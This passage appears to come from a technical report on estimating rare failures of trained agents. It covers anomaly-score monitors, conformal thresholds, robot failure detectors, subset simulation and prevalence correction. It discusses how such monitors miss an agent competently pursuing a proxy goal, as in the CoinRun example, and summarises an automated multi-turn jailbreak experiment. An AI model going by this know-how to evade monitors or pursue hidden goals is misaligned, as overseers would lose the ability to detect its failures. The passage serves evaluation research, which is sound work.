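The alarm rate is informative only if the test runs come from a different policy or different conditions than the calibration runs. For example, if evaluators calibrate on a coin-seeking expert, an alarm rate well above α shows that the tested agent behaves differently. But if the two policies differ only in decisive states, the excess over α can't be larger than the share of runs that reach such a state.

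The conformal guarantee doesn't cover recall either, and would hold even if the score were a random number. Huang and colleagues calibrated 14 combinations of score and camera view at α = 5%. False-alarm rates on new successful runs ranged from 0% to 7.5%, but recall ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%.

### Alarms per step and alarms per run

A threshold can have a low false-alarm rate per step and a high one per run. If 0.1% of ordinary steps set off an alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a 500-step run is

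1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Real steps aren't independent, because a strange moment usually lasts for several steps, so the alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. Evaluators who know only the per-step rate can't narrow the per-run rate beyond a range of 0.1% to 50%. With 500 independent steps, a per-run rate of 10⁻⁵ would require a per-step rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The usual solution is to calibrate on the highest step score in each clean run. A run sets off an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the conformal bound applies to the whole run, however the steps depend on each other.

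*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for a detector called FIPER, which monitors robots that learned from demonstrations and plan a short sequence of actions at a time. FIPER uses two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It is based on the error of a network trained on successful runs to imitate a fixed random network, because that error is larger on unfamiliar images. The second measures how widely scattered the action sequences are when many are sampled from the policy. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. The bound still holds because requiring both can't raise more alarms than using either score alone.

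Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms, but it could make a proxy goal much harder to find. An agent that has learned to run to the right may be quite certain of what to do when the coin is out of place. The image score might be high, but the action score would stay low, so there would be no alarm.

### Thresholds that change during a run

Ordinary scores often rise and fall during a run. Römer and colleagues found that their scores were often lowest at the start. A constant threshold has to be above the usual peaks, so it can miss a score that is unusually high for the start of a run but would be normal later.

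A time-varying threshold follows the usual pattern. To build one with a conformal guarantee, evaluators split the clean runs into two groups. They use the first group to compute the average score μₜ at each step and a scale sₜ for how much scores normally vary there. For each run in the second group, they find its largest departure from the average,

R = maxₜ |zₜ − μₜ| / sₜ,

where zₜ is the score at step t. They then apply the conformal rule to the values of R to get a number h, and set the threshold at step t to μₜ + h·sₜ. Because each run contributes only one value of R, the bound again applies to the whole run.

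Xu and colleagues built thresholds of this kind for their method, FAIL-Detect, with α = 5%. In simulation, with one type of policy, the second group had more than 500 successful runs for each task. On real robots it sometimes had fewer than 19, and in one case only 12. With 12 runs, even the highest value of R cannot give a bound below 1/13, or 7.7%.

They also tested the time-varying threshold on STAC, an existing score that measures how much successive action plans differ. The time-varying threshold detected failures sooner than STAC's constant threshold in all eight simulated settings, but a weighted measure of accuracy fell in three of them.

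Some detectors use a simpler method, setting the threshold at each step from the calibration scores at that step alone. This does not guarantee the false-alarm rate over the whole run, for the reason the 39% example illustrates. Römer and colleagues compared this method with the other two types, averaging over five tasks and target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| FIPER threshold | Bound for the whole run | Recall | False-alarm rate |
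|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Time-varying, calibrated on whole runs | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Set separately at each step | No | 91% | 35% |

FIPER prefers the last type because it predicts failures earlier, which matters if a person has to step in. Evaluators who only need to classify finished runs don't benefit from earlier prediction.

Time-varying thresholds also assume that successful runs follow a similar schedule. As Römer and colleagues explain, a robot that picks up an object on its second attempt will be behind the usual pattern for the rest of the run, and may set off an alarm even if it succeeds. Evaluators also can't calculate a threshold for steps that too few calibration runs reach. In CoinRun, these could include the steps that an agent spends at the wall after missing the coin. Whether those steps set off an alarm would depend on how evaluators extended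 the shorter calibration runs.

Rolland and colleagues match each camera image with the most similar moment in the demonstrations instead of relying on the clock. But this makes the detector less sensitive to steps done in the wrong order. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, each image may look normal on its own.

### Why the guarantee lapses under a held-out shift

The argument from ranks requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A held-out shift breaks this condition, so the calibration no longer limits how many clean runs exceed the threshold. In the FIPER table, the target false-alarm rates averaged 5.5%, but even the two types of threshold with a guarantee gave 13% and 16%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to test runs with changed objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

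Another possible cause is that they used the same successful runs to train the image score and to calibrate the thresholds. A score tends to be lower on runs it was fitted to, which makes the threshold too low for new runs. They suggest that using separate runs for training and calibration, and collecting more calibration runs, could help.

A change of policy can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues found that the trained robot's successful runs had median scores 2.2% to 8.4% lower than expert demonstrations, and the scores were usually less spread out. Thresholds set from the demonstrations would probably have been too high, so the detector would have missed more failures. The researchers calibrated on the robot's own successful runs instead.

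Evaluators can restore the guarantee by recalibrating in the new conditions, as Xu and colleagues did, but they must already know what the shift is and be able to recognise success under it. For CoinRun, they would need runs in which the agent fetched a displaced coin, and choosing those runs means applying the failure predicate that the anomaly score was meant to replace.

They could also include the shift in the calibration sample at its natural frequency. The false-alarm guarantee would then hold on average across all levels, but not for the rare levels on their own. If one level in 50,000 has a displaced coin, every clean run on those levels could set off an alarm, and this would add at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall false-alarm rate. That is far below a 5% target, so the calibration would still be valid.

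### Results for robot detectors

Robot researchers have tested several detectors on recorded failures, so their results include recall as well as false alarms. All of these detectors learn only from successful behaviour.

The main score in FAIL-Detect uses a network that transforms ordinary observations into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce noise of an unusual size, and the score is the square of that size. Xu et al. report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. With the best of their candidate scores in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after seeing the results. Römer et al. and Huang et al. each reimplemented the main score for their own tasks, and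 the table below gives their results.

The surgical detector uses a similar calculation but also takes the robot's commanded actions into account. A model learns which image features to expect given the last four images and the next four commanded actions. It then works backwards from the observed features to the noise that would have produced them. Huang and colleagues tested it on two simulated and two real tasks: picking up a needle, placing a ring over a post, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt. The evaluation set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

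Rolland and colleagues' detector, FIDeL, compares small patches of each camera image with the demonstrations and then uses a second filter to discard harmless anomalies. Its results count single observations, so they aren't comparable with the other rows.

| Detector | Unit | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's main score, tested by Römer and colleagues | Run | 55% | 16% |
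| FAIL-Detect's main score, tested by Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | Run | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| FIPER, threshold set at each step | Run | 91% | 35% |
| FIDeL, after the second filter | Observation | 85.8% | 25.2% |
| Surgical detector, wrist camera | Run | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Surgical detector, fixed camera | Run | 46.2% | 0% |

The surgical detector has by far the best results, but only with the wrist camera. Recall is less than half as high with the fixed camera, which shows the same events from further away. The choice of score matters as much as the camera. When Huang and colleagues kept the model and the wrist camera but scored runs by prediction error, recall fell to 19.7% and the false-alarm rate rose to 7.5%.

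The 2.5% false-alarm rate is two alarms in 80 successful runs. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.7% to 8.7%. Across four training runs with different random seeds, the false-alarm rate with the wrist camera averaged 4.7% and recall averaged 93.4%. These rates may be good enough for a surgeon supervising a robot, but the false-alarm rates are hundreds or thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁵.

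The experimenters also caused most of the failures. They opened the gripper, moved the tissue, put artificial blood on the image or made the instrument drift sideways, and the wrist camera caught 98.7% of these 230 failures. It caught 87.8% of the 90 failures that happened without deliberate interference. Recall was lowest for rings misaligned with the post, at 13 out of 20. A robot making that mistake may move much as it does when it succeeds, but to slightly the wrong place. An agent that competently pursues a proxy goal would presumably be even harder to detect, but none of these experiments tested one.

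### Harmless anomalies and better behaviour

Some false alarms come from chance variation in the score, and others from real anomalies that don't matter. Rolland and colleagues give the examples of a fly landing on the table and an object shifting slightly in the background. In their recordings, someone walked past behind the robot, and loose screws lay on the work surface. These were anomalies but not failures, unlike a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron.

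They labelled anomalies and failures separately, so the difference can be measured. On a soldering task, they first counted every anomaly as something the detector should flag, and then only the failures. The scores and thresholds stayed the same, but the share of normal observations that the detector correctly left unflagged fell by 23%, because "normal" now included harmless anomalies.

FIDeL's second filter is meant to remove these alarms. When the anomaly score exceeds its threshold, FIDeL gives a vision-language model (one that can interpret images and text together) the user's description of the task, the current image, an image from the most similar moment in a demonstration, and a heat map of the suspicious area. The model then identifies what is unusual and classifies it as harmless or as a failure. The filter removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

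This brings a judgement of failure back into the method. The user doesn't have to list every possible failure, which is an advantage over a formal predicate, but the description still has to convey what the robot is supposed to achieve. If a CoinRun agent's task is described as "collect the coin", the filter might report a run past a displaced coin, but it might dismiss the same run if the task is described as "reach the end of the level", which fits the training levels equally well. The filter would have similar trouble with the maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line, unless the user had already decided whether colour or shape defined the goal.

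False alarms can also come from behaviour that is better than the reference. Javid and colleagues' score flagged expert movements, for example, and an agent that finds a shorter route or recovers well from a mistake may also get a high score.

In CoinRun, all the alarms on levels with a displaced coin could come from better behaviour. In the earlier illustration, which took the agent's own training runs as the reference, ignoring a displaced coin scored about 10.9 and fetching it scored about 15.4. A threshold of 12 would therefore flag every run in which the agent fetched the coin and none in which it ignored the coin. A second filter with the right task description could dismiss these alarms, but it would miss the runs in which the agent ignored the coin, because it only receives runs that have already set off an alarm.

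## Running the estimator on an anomaly score

Evaluators who have an anomaly score S and a threshold γ can run a rare-event estimator on them in two ways. They can define the event as a score at or above the threshold, which gives an estimate of the alarm rate, q = P(S(τ) ≥ γ). Or they can use the score only to steer the simulation towards unusual runs, and have a person or a program decide separately which runs failed. Steering can give an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate p even if the score is poor. An unbiased estimate of the alarm rate is also unbiased for p only if q happens to equal p, because the calculation doesn't use whether a run failed.

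### Steering without biasing the estimate

Chemists use a steering method called the weighted ensemble to simulate rare events such as protein folding. It runs many simulations in parallel and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At regular intervals it copies some simulations, dividing the weight among the copies, and merges others, adding their weights. The weight that reaches the folded state shows how often the protein folds. Evaluators could treat an agent's runs the same way and add up the weights of those that failed.

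The choice of which simulations to copy affects the estimate's precision but not its average. *Protein–protein binding pathways and calculations of rate constants using fully-continuous, explicit-solvent simulations* points out that researchers can replace the guide partway through, because the weights don't depend on it. That study also set up its simulations so that the researchers could refine the definition of the target state afterwards. This would suit evaluators who are looking for a goal nobody has thought of, since they could watch the runs before deciding what counts as a failure. They would then need fresh runs for the estimate, because a failure they noticed by chance is probably over-represented in the runs where they noticed it.

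The separate check has to include runs that never set off an alarm. Evaluators who check only the alarms estimate P(τ ∈ E and S(τ) ≥ γ), which equals the recall times the failure rate, r·p. If p is 10⁻⁵ and the score flags one failure in ten, their estimate will be 10⁻⁶.

Some evidence suggests that an anomaly score can help choose which trajectories to copy. Leung, Frazee and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning of Progress Coordinates during Weighted Ensemble Simulations*, simulated the folding of a small protein with 72 trajectories at a time. They used an autoencoder to compress each protein shape to three numbers, then identified outliers by comparing the density of data around each point with the density around its neighbours. Copying outliers made the estimate of the folding rate more than three times as efficient. However, of the twelve most unusual trajectories, only the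 six closest to the folded structure could be copied, so the selection also relied on a known target.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one run. Bose, Kilinc and Dickson (2025) write in *Markov State Models with Weighted Ensemble Simulation* that the weight reaching the target depends exponentially on how many times a trajectory splits on the way, and can vary by orders of magnitude between runs.

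### Subset simulation on a score

Subset simulation, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, can use an anomaly score in either way. Suppose a list of independent standard normal numbers determines everything random in a run, including the level, the chance events and the agent's choices. The evaluators draw 1,000 lists, run the agent with each and keep the 100 highest-scoring runs as survivors. The lowest score among the survivors is the first threshold, γ₁.

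To mutate a survivor, the algorithm adds a small random amount to each number z in its list. It accepts the new value z′ with probability min(1, φ(z′)/φ(z)), where φ is the normal density, which keeps the list plausible. For example, it accepts a move from 1 to 1.5 with probability 54%. The agent then runs with the new list. If the run scores at least γ₁, it joins the population. Otherwise, the algorithm counts the previous run again. Nine steps from each survivor bring the population back to 1,000. These runs are distributed roughly like ordinary runs that score at least γ₁.

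The evaluators repeat these steps until the next threshold would reach γ. If they have set four thresholds by then, and 150 of the 1,000 runs in the last population reach γ, the estimate is

q̂ = 0.1⁴ × 150/1,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

This takes 4,600 runs, since each new population includes 100 old runs. The relative error would be about 20% if the runs in each population were independent, but it is larger in practice because mutated runs resemble their parents. 4,600 ordinary runs would usually produce no alarms.

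Setting the thresholds from the data reduces precision only slightly. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that for large populations the variance is the same as with the best possible fixed thresholds. The choice of mutation matters more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the gradient of the score to propose better moves, but many simulators of agents and environments don't provide that gradient.

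Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to easily measured scores, such as the length or repetitiveness of a language model's response. A fixed formula uses a second model's representations of words to turn each list of random numbers into a prompt. They tested ten open-weight models along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that as few as 200 evaluations were enough to find responses that consumed excessive resources and estimate their probability. These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

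Their method needs no labelled failures because the event they want to count is an extremely long response, which wastes computing power whatever caused it. An anomaly score can go through the same steps, but an unusual run may do no harm.

To estimate p instead of q, the evaluators keep the discarded runs and check them all for failure. Each run in the first population has a weight of 1/1,000, each run in the second has 1/10,000, and so on. The estimate of p is the total weight of the failing runs, with each run counted at the stage where the algorithm discarded it, or in the last population if it was never discarded. This is right on average, apart from the small bias of subset simulation. But if the true rate is 10⁻⁵, one failure among the 900 runs discarded at the first threshold adds 10⁻³ to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate. With a score unrelated to failure, the estimate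 would therefore usually be zero and occasionally far too high.

### The ideal guide

In theory, the best guide is the probability that the run will eventually fail, given its current state. Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues (2022) call this the committor function in *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis*. The function is 0 in states from which failure is impossible and 1 once failure is certain.

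The theory mostly concerns a version of splitting that copies runs from partway through. The algorithm records the highest guide value each run reaches and removes the runs with the lowest values. It replaces them by copying other runs up to the threshold and continuing the copies with fresh random events. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that the resulting estimates are unbiased for any guide, although details of the copying step strongly affect their quality.

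The guide does affect the variance. With n runs in the population, *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that, for large n, the variance of the estimate is between

−p² log(p)/n and 2p(1 − p)/n.

The committor, the ideal guide, gives the lower value. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) notes that the upper value is twice the variance of direct simulation with the same n. For p = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, these formulas give a relative error of 11% with the ideal guide, about 1,000% with direct simulation and up to 1,400% with a bad guide.

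This comparison favours splitting, because its n runs need many more simulations. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, put the cost at about t·n·log(n)·log(1/p) simulator calls, where t is the number of mutation steps in each chain. With t = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 800,000 calls for p = 10⁻⁵, roughly a tenth of what direct simulation would need for the same 11% error. For p = 10⁻⁹, the saving is a factor of more than 30,000. (The cheaper procedure with 4,600 runs has larger errors because it uses fewer thresholds and less mutation.)

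The committor is unknown in practice, since knowing its value at the start of a run would mean already knowing the failure probability. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) calls knowledge of the committor a very strong assumption. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates the committor from data, which saves users from designing a guide and can give more precise results than one they design themselves. But this still requires a definition of the event, because the committor is the probability of reaching it.

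Chennetier and colleagues study a cooling pool for spent nuclear fuel, where the water boils away only if several components fail and repairs come too late. This problem is favourable because it has intermediate states that a guide can use. For example, a pool with two of its three cooling lines out of action is closer to disaster than one with all three working. The researchers use known combinations of component failures to approximate the committor.

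In CoinRun, the committor changes in one jump. Suppose, as before, that one level in 50,000 has a displaced coin and the agent misses half of those coins. Before the simulator generates the level, the probability of a missed coin is 10⁻⁵. Afterwards it is 0.5 if the coin is displaced and 0 if it isn't. Because a coin is either displaced or not, subset simulation would have no intermediate stage on the way to a displaced coin, even with the exact committor.

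Importance sampling could still use the committor by multiplying the probability of each random event by the committor after the event divided by the committor before it. For a displaced coin, this factor is 0.5/10⁻⁵ = 50,000, so every simulated level would have a displaced coin. But evaluators who knew enough to make this adjustment would already know that the coin's position matters.

An anomaly score can even steer the estimator towards the wrong runs. In the earlier illustration with the agent's own training runs as the reference, fetching a displaced coin scored 15.4 and running past it scored 10.9. An algorithm guided by that score would correctly favour levels with displaced coins, but among runs on those levels it would copy the ones in which the agent got the coin.

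### Learned scores in SCARCE

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) replaced the hand-written score in subset simulation with a learned one. A neural network, the encoder, turns each sample into a list of numbers called an embedding. A function called a ruler then scores the embedding by how close it is to known failures. One ruler measures how far the embedding lies along the line from the average normal sample to the average failure. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the cluster of failures. The thresholds, survivors and mutations work as before.

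SCARCE relies on labelled failures at several points, even though it appears to estimate failure rates without a written failure predicate.

| Step in SCARCE | Does it need labelled failures? |
|---|---|
| Train the encoder | Not always, but checking that it separates failures from normal samples does |
| Build the ruler | Usually. One successful ruler uses only the direction in which the embeddings vary most |
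| Choose among rulers, and decide which end means failure | Yes |
| Set the final threshold in the jailbreak study | Yes, as a percentile of the failures' scores |
| Set intermediate thresholds, mutate survivors and multiply the probabilities | No |
| Correct the alarm rate using precision and recall | Yes |

Wang and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate doesn't exceed P/δ at any level, where P is the true probability of reaching the thresholds that the algorithm chose. For δ = 0.05, the estimate could still be 20 times too high. The proof assumes that the estimate at each level isn't too high on average. They say this held in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed in general.

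They describe the reported probability as a statistically valid upper bound, but the inequality only limits overestimates. With an estimate of 10⁻⁵, we could be 95% confident that P is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the inequality wouldn't limit how far P could be above 10⁻⁵. For safety, an underestimate is usually the more dangerous error, and a search that missed most of the failures would easily satisfy this bound.

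In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues estimated how often random changes to an MNIST image of a handwritten digit change a classifier's answer. They screened 13 rulers on 50 images and tested the best five on another 100, using a million altered copies of each image as the reference. The reference failure rate averaged 4.03 × 10⁻³. The five rulers' averages ranged from 4.02 to 4.03 × 10⁻³, while conventional subset simulation averaged 9.64 × 10⁻³. The mean absolute error of subset simulation was 400 to 500 times larger than that of the rulers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a threshold that was too loose.

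The accuracy is impressive, but the rulers used 0.66 to 0.71 million queries per image, not much less than the million used for the reference. At a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, direct simulation reaches 10% accuracy with about 25,000 queries, so this was hardly a rare-event problem. The screening is also discouraging for anomaly scores, because rulers based on distance from the known failures did better than those based on distance from normal samples in every family where Wang and colleagues compared the two.

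The second experiment concerned jailbreaks, in which a user gets a language model to produce content that its safety rules forbid. Wang and colleagues used one language model to attack another over several turns, and a third, Llama Guard, to judge the responses. They took the embeddings from inside Llama Guard. To represent a large population of mostly harmless users, they assumed that a fraction η were attackers and multiplied the attack success rate by η. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so the event was rare only because of this multiplication.

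With the best ruler, the estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6% for values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. But the reference rates were uncertain by an average of 27.9%, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows agreement with a noisy reference. Some agreement was also likely because the calibration and the reference both come from labelled data on the same attacks.

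The anomaly score was then tested on attacks in a different style. The estimate's error was 2.93% when precision and recall were remeasured on these attacks, and about 42% with the original values. More sampling didn't fix the error from using the original values. In a test with η = 0.0001, ten times as many samples and more rounds brought the recalibrated estimate from 1.45 to 1.07 times the target, but moved the uncorrected estimate further away, from 0.81 to 0.60 times the target. Recalibration needs labelled examples of the new kind of failure, which evaluators don't have when they are worried about a goal they haven't thought of.

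Choosing the ruler was difficult even with labels. The Mahalanobis ruler was among the best five for the digits, but its error averaged 56.6% in the jailbreak study. A logistic regression trained on labelled jailbreaks separated them from other responses better than any other ruler by a standard measure, yet its error averaged 115% because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. At η = 0.001, harmless responses double the estimate even if they are a thousand times less likely than attackers' responses to reach the threshold.

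### MDPFuzz and its replication

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, searches for starting states that make a trained agent crash, collide or otherwise fail. It uses unusualness to guide the search and a separate test to detect failure. It keeps a pool of starting states, mutates one at a time and runs the agent from the result. If the agent fails, MDPFuzz records the failure. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the pool if the agent earned less reward than before or the run has a low estimated density.

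The density of a run with states s₀, s₁ and so on is

p(s₀) × Πₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)/p(sₜ),

where two mixtures of normal distributions, fitted during the search, supply the densities for single states and for pairs. By keeping low-density runs, MDPFuzz favours behaviour that it hasn't seen before. Pang and colleagues reported that this found more failures than the same search without the density rule.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result. They found serious bugs in the original code, corrected them and ran both versions for the same amount of time. They then wrote their own implementation, added three environments and gave every method 5,000 tests.

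| Use case | Corrected original code | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | Better without the density rule | 175% more failures without it |
| CARLA (driving) | Better with the density rule | 33% more failures without it |
| Coop Navi (cooperative navigation) | Better without it | No clear difference |
| Bipedal Walker | Better without it | No clear difference |
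| Cart Pole | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Taxi | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Lunar Lander | Not tested | Both versions equal to random testing |

The density rule also takes time. In every case except CARLA, the new implementation spent more time calculating densities than running the agent. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings and found none that made the rule worthwhile.

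These results don't rule out other anomaly scores. Most of the density values were either close to zero or enormous, so the score could do little more than sort runs into two groups. The version without the density rule still used the true reward, which evaluators looking for an unknown goal might not have. Neither study tested the density rule on its own.

Lunar Lander is the most relevant case for rare failures, because the agent failed on only about 0.5% of starting states, by far the lowest rate of the seven. That is still 500 times higher than a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Neither search did better there than random testing, even though the failures were concentrated in regions that a good search should have been able to exploit.

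### When the search can't reach a decisive state

If the failure rate is 10⁻⁵, the chance that the first 1,000 runs contain no failure is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000, or 99%. Subset simulation is designed for this, and starts from runs that haven't failed but are closer to failing than most. The lack of failures becomes a problem when the runs with the highest anomaly scores are no closer to failing than the rest.

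Suppose a score based on actions is highest for CoinRun levels full of monsters, because the agent has to jump so often. Mutating the top 100 runs then produces levels with even more monsters. If the level generator chooses the coin's position independently, each mutated run still has only a one in 50,000 chance of having a displaced coin. Over all 4,600 runs, the chance of seeing a displaced coin is at most about 9%, and the chance of seeing the agent miss one is under 5%. The algorithm would still finish normally and report an alarm rate, and nothing in the output would show that it had missed this kind of failure.

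Small mutations make the search less likely to succeed. If the coin is displaced when one number in the list exceeds 4.1, which happens about once in 50,000 draws, a chain that starts near zero needs many steps in the right direction. These steps don't raise the score until the coin moves, so the algorithm doesn't favour them. Copying a run from partway through doesn't help either, because by then the simulator has fixed the coin's position.

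A score based on the whole screen could help if the coin's position varied continuously. A coin slightly to the left of the wall might score a little higher than usual, and one further away higher still, so the algorithm could move the coin away from the wall in stages. This requires the score to respond to a small object that never moved in training, and the response must be large enough to stand out from every other source of high scores.

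Suppose levels full of monsters set off alarms at a rate of 10⁻³ and displaced coins set them off at 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 2% of the alarms in the last population should involve displaced coins. But 98% of first populations contain no displaced coin, and if the survivors all have levels full of monsters, their descendants probably will too. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* describes how, when failures occur in several separate regions, the chains can get trapped in one of them and give an inaccurate estimate. To prevent this, its method keeps survivors in several directions at every stage. Anomaly scores are especially prone to this problem because a run can be unusual in many unrelated ways.

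Evaluators may do better by deliberately making rare conditions more common. If the level generator has 20 settings, they could pick one at random in half of the runs and give it one of its rare values, then correct for the oversampling with importance weights. The coin would be displaced in about one run in 40, or 115 of 4,600 runs. Evaluators wouldn't need to know in advance that the coin mattered, only that its position was one of the settings. They would still need to tell which of those 115 runs were failures, and an anomaly score can't do this reliably if it is just as high when the agent fetches the coin.

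### Why the likeliest anomaly is usually harmless

Stress testing looks for the most probable failing run. With an anomaly score in place of the failure predicate, the problem becomes

maximise log d(τ) subject to S(τ) ≥ γ,

where d(τ) is the ordinary probability of the run. Corso and colleagues describe a two-part objective for such searches. It measures how close a run is to failing until the search finds a failure, and after that it favours more probable failures. With the substitution, the search climbs towards a high score until it sets off an alarm and then looks for a more ordinary way to set one off.

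The search therefore favours common anomalies. A crowd of monsters that occurs in one level in 1,000 reduces the log probability of a run by 6.9, while a displaced coin reduces it by 10.8. If both reach the threshold and the runs are otherwise equally likely, the search will return the crowd, which is 50 times as probable. This preference is useful with an ordinary failure predicate, such as a collision, because only failures satisfy it, but the most probable run that reaches an anomaly threshold need not be a failure.

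The preference is even less useful when the score is −log p_ref(τ) and the reference is the agent's own ordinary behaviour. p_ref and d are then nearly the same, so an alarm means that d(τ) is at most e^(−γ). The most probable run that satisfies this condition only just reaches the threshold, so it is the least anomalous run that raises an alarm. Raising γ gives a stranger run but doesn't make it more likely to be a failure.

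Using a second policy as the reference removes the effect of a crowded level from the score, since both policies face the same monsters. The search would then return the most probable difference between the two policies, which is likely to be a habit, such as jumping slightly early. Evaluators could exclude each harmless difference as they find it, much as Lee and colleagues penalised encounters in which pilots ignored the system's advice. For each exclusion, someone has to decide that a kind of behaviour is harmless and then run the search again. If they exclude too broad a category, such as every run in which the agent doesn't jump when the expert does, they will also exclude the runs in which the agent passes beneath the coin.

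## Converting an alarm rate into a failure rate

An estimator that runs on an anomaly score returns the alarm rate q, but evaluators want the failure rate p. Doctors face the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test. Some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative, so the share who test positive isn't the share who are sick. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and researchers have recently begun applying it to language models that grade the output of other models.

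### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Every alarm comes from either a failing run or a non-failing one. Failing runs are a share p of all runs, and each sets off an alarm with probability r, the recall. The others are a share 1 − p, and each sets off an alarm with probability α, the false-alarm rate. Therefore

q = rp + α(1 − p).

Moving α to the left gives q − α = (r − α)p, so as long as r and α differ,

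p = (q − α)/(r − α).

The numerator is the amount by which the observed alarm rate exceeds that of an agent that never fails. Dividing by r − α scales this excess up to allow for the failures that the score misses.

Another way to get p is to multiply the alarm rate by the precision and divide by the recall, as SCARCE does. This is the same identity. Precision is the share of alarms that are failures, or rp/q, so

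q × precision / r = q × (rp/q) / r = p.

The two versions need different measurements, however. For the first, evaluators measure α on runs they know to be clean. For the second, they review a sample of the alarms and count the real failures.

### Precision when failures are rare

Suppose p is 10⁻⁴, r is 0.9 and α is 1%. A million runs then include 100 failures, of which 90 set off an alarm. The other 999,900 runs produce 9,999 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of the alarms are failures, so a reviewer would check about 112 alarms, on average, for each failure found.

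Precision depends on how common failures are, so evaluators can't measure it on one collection of runs and apply it to another. If they tested this score on a collection in which half the runs were failures, 98.9% of the alarms would be real. Using that figure in the rare-failure setting would give a failure rate of 1.1%, about 110 times too high.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with a detector that uses stock-index futures prices to identify official economic announcements. They could check every detection against the official announcement dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement, precision was 100%. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. On a range of mid-month business days, about 10% were real and precision fell to 18%.

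Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The formula rp/q gave 17.7%, but it used the detector's recall on each set of dates, which also varied, from 90% on the Federal Reserve's calendar to about two thirds on the other two. Identifying the false detections required the official dates.

### Errors in the false-alarm rate

Suppose evaluators measure an alarm rate of 1.02% and believe that α is 1% and r is 0.9. The corrected failure rate is 0.0002/0.89, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If α is really 1.05%, the same formula gives −3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is impossible. If α is 0.95%, it gives 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. An error of 0.05 percentage points in α therefore shifts the estimate by more than twice its original value. An error in recall has much less effect, since lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 only raises the estimate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

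Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. (Specificity is the medical term for 1 − α.) If evaluators estimate q from N runs, r from M known failures and α from K clean runs, the formula simplifies to

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/N + p² r(1 − r)/M + (1 − p)² α(1 − α)/K] / (r − α)².

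The recall term contains p², so it almost vanishes when failures are rare, but the false-alarm term does not shrink as p falls. With p = 10⁻⁴ and the same r and α as before, estimating r from 100 known failures would add an error of about 3% of p, while estimating α from 100,000 clean runs would add an error of about 350% of p.

Medical surveys have the same difficulty at much higher rates. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, reanalyse a survey of COVID-19 antibodies among Melbourne blood donors in late 2020. They plot the error in the raw positive rate for nine levels of prevalence, from 0.1% to 99.9%. When the condition is rare, the false-alarm rate accounts for nearly all the error, and recall hardly matters.

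In the Melbourne survey, 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive, or 1.6%. The test had detected 97 of 102 known infections and given 3 false positives on 800 samples from before the pandemic. With these rates, the corrected prevalence is 1.3%. But with only three false positives in 800 samples, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.08% to 1.1%, and over that range the corrected prevalence falls from 1.6% to 0.5%. Varying the recall over its 95% interval only moves the prevalence between about 1.25% and 1.4%.

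Kuh and colleagues investigated because their estimate of prevalence kept falling as they added variables such as postcode and age group to their statistical model. They traced this to the false-alarm rate, which the model was estimating at the same time. Each added variable changed the model's assumptions about prevalence, which changed its estimate of the false-alarm rate and lowered the prevalence estimate further. Because there were so few false positives from which to estimate the false-alarm rate, seemingly unrelated modelling choices could affect the prevalence estimate.

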